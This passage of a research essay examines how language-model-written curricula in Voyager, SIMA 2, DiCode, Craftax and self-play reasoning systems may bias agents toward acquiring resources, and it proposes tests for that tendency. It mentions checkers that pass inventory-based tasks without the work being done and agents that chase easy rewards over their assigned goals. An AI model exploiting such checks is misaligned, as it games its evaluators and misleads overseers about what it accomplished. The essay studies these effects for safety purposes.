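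The library lets later skills build on earlier ones. For example, a program for mining cobblestone first checks whether the player has a wooden pickaxe and, if not, calls the program for making one.

### What the prompt asks for

The prompt gives GPT-4 the broad aim of discovering and accomplishing as many diverse things as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. The detailed instructions are much narrower. They require GPT-4 to be specific about which resources to collect, what to craft and which creatures to kill. They explain "novel and interesting" as looking for rare resources, upgrading tools and equipment with better materials, and discovering new things. In the only worked example, the player has an empty inventory and the next task is to get a wood log.

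The prompt also lists six task formats: mine, craft, smelt, kill, cook and equip. Four of these verbs produce an item and "equip" requires one, so even if formats were drawn uniformly, five out of six tasks on average would be about getting or using items.

The information GPT-4 receives about the player also favors tasks about materials and tools. For the first 15 tasks, its prompt includes the player's basic materials and tools but not the player's health or hunger or the time of day, so little in it would prompt a suggestion to eat or rest. After that, GPT-3.5 adds background knowledge by generating and answering questions about the game. Its instructions contain 12 examples of good questions, ten about materials, food, items or tools and two about monsters.

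The prompt forbids tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading. Wang and colleagues explain that Voyager can't verify such tasks from the player's status, because the version of GPT-4 they used took text but not images as input. A separate rule forbids building a shelter even at night, because the player should keep exploring. When people acted as the critic or broke the project into steps, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal.

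These bans raise the share of acquisition goals, but they also remove building and trading, which are some of the best reasons to own things. A house takes a lot of wood, and Minecraft's villagers sell goods for emeralds, so a chest full of wood or emeralds helps with fewer goals under the bans.

### How the checker favours possessions

The critic's instructions contain seven worked examples, and five of them depend on what the player is carrying. To check whether the player has killed a zombie, for instance, the critic looks for rotten flesh, which zombies drop. A fight therefore counts only if the player has the right item afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider.

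The critic also accepts inventories that hold more than the task requires. A player with four logs passes a task to mine three. The Craftax-Classic goals described earlier require exact amounts. Because the critic looks at the final inventory, a player who already has five pieces of raw iron might pass "mine 5 iron ore" without digging. If an agent learned from these verdicts, a large stock would look useful for mining tasks, and a piece of rotten flesh would look useful for fighting zombies.

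A checker can change a goal prior substantially. Suppose 40% of a proposer's tasks are about acquisition, and the checker can verify 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. If the system keeps only the tasks it can verify, the share about acquisition rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 75%. If the checker could verify 80% of the other tasks, the share would be 43%, close to the proposer's original 40%.

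Voyager's ban is broader than it needs to be, given what its critic can check. One of the critic's examples is a planting task, which it checks by looking for wheat and farmland among the nearby blocks. A program can also check some kinds of building, though this works better for machines than for builds such as haunted houses. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) sets construction tasks in Minecraft and tests the results with a script that, for example, presses a button and records what happens.

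Most of Voyager's bias toward acquiring items therefore comes from the prompt and the checker. GPT-4 mainly selects which item to pursue next. It might have chosen similar tasks without the prompt's instructions, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

The lists of what Voyager collected fit this explanation. In all three main runs, it obtained a full set of iron armour, as the instruction to upgrade equipment would suggest. Armour is less useful here than in the ordinary game, because a player who dies in Voyager's version keeps all their possessions. Voyager also obtained a hoe in every run, although a hoe is mainly for preparing soil and the prompt forbids planting. The only run to produce a diamond tool made a sword, which gives access to no new materials, whereas a diamond pickaxe would have let the player mine obsidian. Voyager seems to have collected items more for their novelty,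 as instructed, than for what they would let it do later.

### What the 93% drop shows

Voyager found 63 different items on average within 160 rounds of prompting, while AutoGPT, the best of the three other agents, found about 19. Wang and colleagues told the other three agents to explore and get as many items as possible, so the comparison tests how well each agent collects items, not whether it would choose to collect them.

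To find out how much the choice of tasks mattered, the researchers replaced GPT-4's proposals with a random curriculum, which drew each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items the agent obtained fell by 93%, which would leave about four of the original 63.

Every task in the random curriculum was to obtain an item, so that curriculum was at least as acquisitive as Voyager's own. This result therefore doesn't show that an acquisitive goal prior works better than a uniform one. The random curriculum also contained no impossible goals, while GPT-4 occasionally proposed tasks involving things that do not exist in the game, such as a copper sword.

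The main difference was the order. Wang and colleagues point out that some tasks may be too hard if the agent attempts them too early. A random draw might ask a player with no tools for a diamond sword. A failed task uses up four rounds, so 160 rounds allow only 40 failures. If just one of the 101 items is a sensible next step, 40 random draws will include it only about a third of the time. (Voyager can do somewhat better than that, since a single program may gather several materials on the way.)

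Ordering the tasks was not enough by itself to match GPT-4's curriculum. The researchers also wrote a fixed list of ten tasks that starts with three wood logs and ends with a diamond. Agents using that list found fewer items than agents using GPT-4's curriculum, which can respond to the player's situation and doesn't stop at a diamond.

These comparisons all count what an agent obtains from a fresh start, so none of them measures a value gap. An iron pickaxe may be just as useful under the random curriculum, since many of the 101 items require one, but an agent that keeps failing never gets to use it.

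Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer. They moved the player to a new world with an empty inventory and tested Voyager, with and without its skill library, on four tasks it had not attempted before. The table gives the average number of rounds in the successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
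| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

(All the attempts succeeded except one at the diamond pickaxe without the library.)

The library is a capability, and the difference in each row is a kind of per-goal gap between having it and not having it. In all four tasks the goal is to obtain something, so the results show that practice at acquiring things helps with acquiring other things, but not how much it would help with goals such as building or exploring. The experiment also didn't compare libraries built from different mixes of tasks.

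Voyager can't show what training would instil, because it doesn't train a network. GPT-4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same throughout, and everything Voyager learns is stored in its library and its lists of past tasks. It has no value function whose estimate of an iron pickaxe could rise or fall.

### SIMA 2: from people's tasks to Gemini's

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 does change its weights. It is a version of the language model Gemini that sees a video game's screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) first trained it to imitate human players and then used reinforcement learning. Without this game training, the same small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2% of the tasks that programs could check, while SIMA 2 came close to human performance.

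People suggested most of the tasks for this first stage of reinforcement learning. The team placed paid participants at random points in a game and asked them to look around and suggest several things a player could do from there. It then added goals that players in recordings happened to reach, much as hindsight relabelling does. The team kept only tasks that a person could finish within a time limit and a program could check.

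Checking was a constraint here too, because commercial games don't usually reveal their internal state. The team's tests for these games instead use on-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's key presses. For example, a message that the player has picked up wood is easy to detect. For tasks with no such signal, the team had five people watch each video, which is expensive.

SIMA 2 could then keep learning from tasks set by Gemini. One Gemini model proposes tasks the agent can probably do from its current situation. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on these scored attempts.

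A checker that scores videos can assess many outcomes that never appear in an inventory. The team tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on, using a fixed set of tasks that included gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter, putting out a campfire and opening menus. SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first, but after several rounds of training it passed the success threshold on all of them.

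The scoring also rewards directness, which means taking no unnecessary actions. An agent that stops to collect sticks on its way to the shelter would probably lose points, even if the sticks would have been useful later. This discourages gathering spare resources, whatever share of the tasks are about gathering.

The team had Gemini set the tasks in ASKA and told it to focus on skills that help a player progress, including resource gathering, crafting, using menus and building. Gemini also received the agent's results, so it could assign more practice in weak skills such as crafting. The resulting agent got much further along the tech tree than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

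However, people gave the agent its instructions in that final test. It had learned to gather and build when told to, but the test didn't show whether it would choose to. The team doesn't report how often Gemini proposed each kind of task. Even a high share of gathering and crafting tasks would be weak evidence of Gemini's own preferences, because the team had asked it for those tasks.

The team also trained SIMA 2 in realistic worlds generated by another Google DeepMind model, Genie 3. Most tasks there involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Training in city scenes improved the agent's scores on nearly all the city tasks and most of the tests in natural landscapes. So the training method doesn't require an emphasis on acquisition, which in ASKA came from the game and the team's instructions.

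### Craftax: rewards that compete with the goals

DiCode trains agents on versions of Craftax written by a language model. It uses each new version whose code runs, and later repeats those that the agent solves only some of the time.

In Mitsides and colleagues' work, the model's goals conflicted with the rewards built into the game. Craftax gives rewards early on for things like collecting resources and eating. They explain that without a large bonus for reaching the model's goal, agents pursue these easy rewards and ignore the goal. The model then can't distinguish tasks that are too hard from tasks the agent ignored.

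Their solution was a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game. An agent that has been earning 20 points gets a bonus of at least 40. The effect on learning is similar to making the model's goals much more frequent.

DiCode also gives no reward for an achievement that the agent's starting position already satisfies. As the agent improves, the model sometimes makes the task harder by removing resources it provided in earlier versions. The agent must then gather them itself, so gathering becomes a means to the same goal.

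### Asking a language model which goals help with others

A language model can also judge which goals are useful for reaching other goals. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* does this with 256 goals in Craftax. The researchers supply the goals, and before training starts, the model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how useful learning one goal would be for learning another.

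To calculate a goal's *downstream potential*, the program then multiplies the importance of each other goal by the strength of the best chain of links from the first goal to that one, and adds up the results. Suppose the link from making a wooden pickaxe to collecting stone has strength 0.9, and the link from collecting stone to placing a furnace has strength 0.8. If each link is also multiplied by a penalty of 0.9, the chain from the pickaxe to the furnace has strength 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Links to goals the agent has already mastered no longer count. The program gives extra practice to goals with both high downstream potential and recent learning progress.

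This is close to asking which goals are instrumentally useful, and it favours the pickaxe only because of what the pickaxe leads to. When the target was placing a furnace, agents trained with the model's judgements succeeded 79% of the time after about 1.5 billion steps. Agents that relied on learning progress alone or practised only the target never succeeded. When the target was collecting 64 pieces of wood, agents succeeded 17% of the time with the model's judgements and never without them.

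Some of the benefit remained even when the researchers shuffled the labels on the model's links, which should have made its advice useless. In the successful furnace runs, getting a wooden pickaxe still happened to have a high rating after the shuffle. Practising that one prerequisite may matter more than knowing accurately how all the goals relate.

When all 256 goals were equally important, the judgements sped up early learning, but ordinary agents eventually performed about as well without them. The benefit lasted for agents that could reuse behaviour learned for one goal while pursuing another. These agents succeeded 31.3% of the time on average, compared with 25.5% using learning progress alone.

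### Code and reasoning tasks

Outside games, many language models now train on problems written by a language model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a proposer writes problems and a solver, often a copy of the same model, attempts them. The problems must be solvable, varied and suited to the solver's current ability. The proposer is often rewarded for *learnability*, the same idea DiCode uses to choose which tasks to repeat.

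One reason to avoid very hard problems is that many of these methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem, and there is nothing to compare if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the results are mixed more than 99% of the time if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but only about 8% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

*SWE-growth* (2026) applies this approach to agents that repair software. A teacher creates repair tasks and adjusts them as the student's abilities change. The teacher can change which skills the student practises, but the setting fixes the kind of goal, since every task is a repair.

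*CompassPlay* (2026) notes that two problems with the same success rate can train different skills. It therefore rewards the proposer more for a problem if training on it would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a fixed set of reference problems with known solutions. The researchers trained a solver on coding problems in this way and tracked its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Whoever chooses the reference problems strongly influences the goal prior, even though a language model writes every training problem.

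According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), proposers left without guidance tend to favour tidy, familiar tasks like those in their original training data and to neglect rare but demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors. When answers can't be checked automatically, the proposer also has no reliable success rate to show whether a task is too easy or too hard. Favouring familiar tasks narrows the goal prior, but this need not widen a value gap.

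What counts as a resource is also less obvious in this kind of work. A solver that answers one self-contained question has nothing to stockpile. A software agent could benefit from reusable tools, a good set of tests or permission to change more files. But if every task starts with a fresh copy of the software, nothing the agent builds during one repair will help with the next.

None of these systems trains on everyday computer use, such as booking travel or managing files. SIMA 2 comes closest because it works with a screen, keyboard and mouse, but all its tasks are in games and other virtual worlds.

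### The missing test

None of the papers on Voyager, SIMA 2, DiCode or the 256 Craftax goals tests whether different mixes of tasks make agents seek resources or keep their options open. They measure items found, game scores, progress along a tech tree or success at particular goals. An agent can improve on all of these without valuing a well-equipped state more than its training goals justify.

The experiment with 256 goals could provide part of the answer with little extra work. Its researchers trained the same kind of agent on several goal priors, including a uniform one over the 256 goals. Each agent has a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates value from the current situation and goal. Someone could place each agent in the same spot with and without an iron pickaxe, average the difference in the critic's estimates over all 256 goals, and compare that average between agents. They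 would also have to check the estimates against the agents' actual success rates.

Testing whether the agents would get a pickaxe without being asked requires a different experiment. One could ask an agent to drink some water, leave a spare pickaxe a few steps off the direct route, and announce a second goal only after the agent has finished the first. An agent that keeps its options open would take the pickaxe in case the second goal required it.

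The agents in the 256-goal experiment have no reason to prepare for unknown goals, whatever their mix of goals, because each episode ends as soon as they reach a goal. They can learn that a pickaxe helps them get diamonds, but not that it is worth carrying one before they know their next goal. In SIMA 2's training with Gemini, the task can change while the game continues, so something the agent picks up for one task may still be there for the next. But if each attempt is scored separately, the agent earns no credit for having prepared. To learn to prepare for unknown goals, an agent needs rewards that cover several goals in a row.
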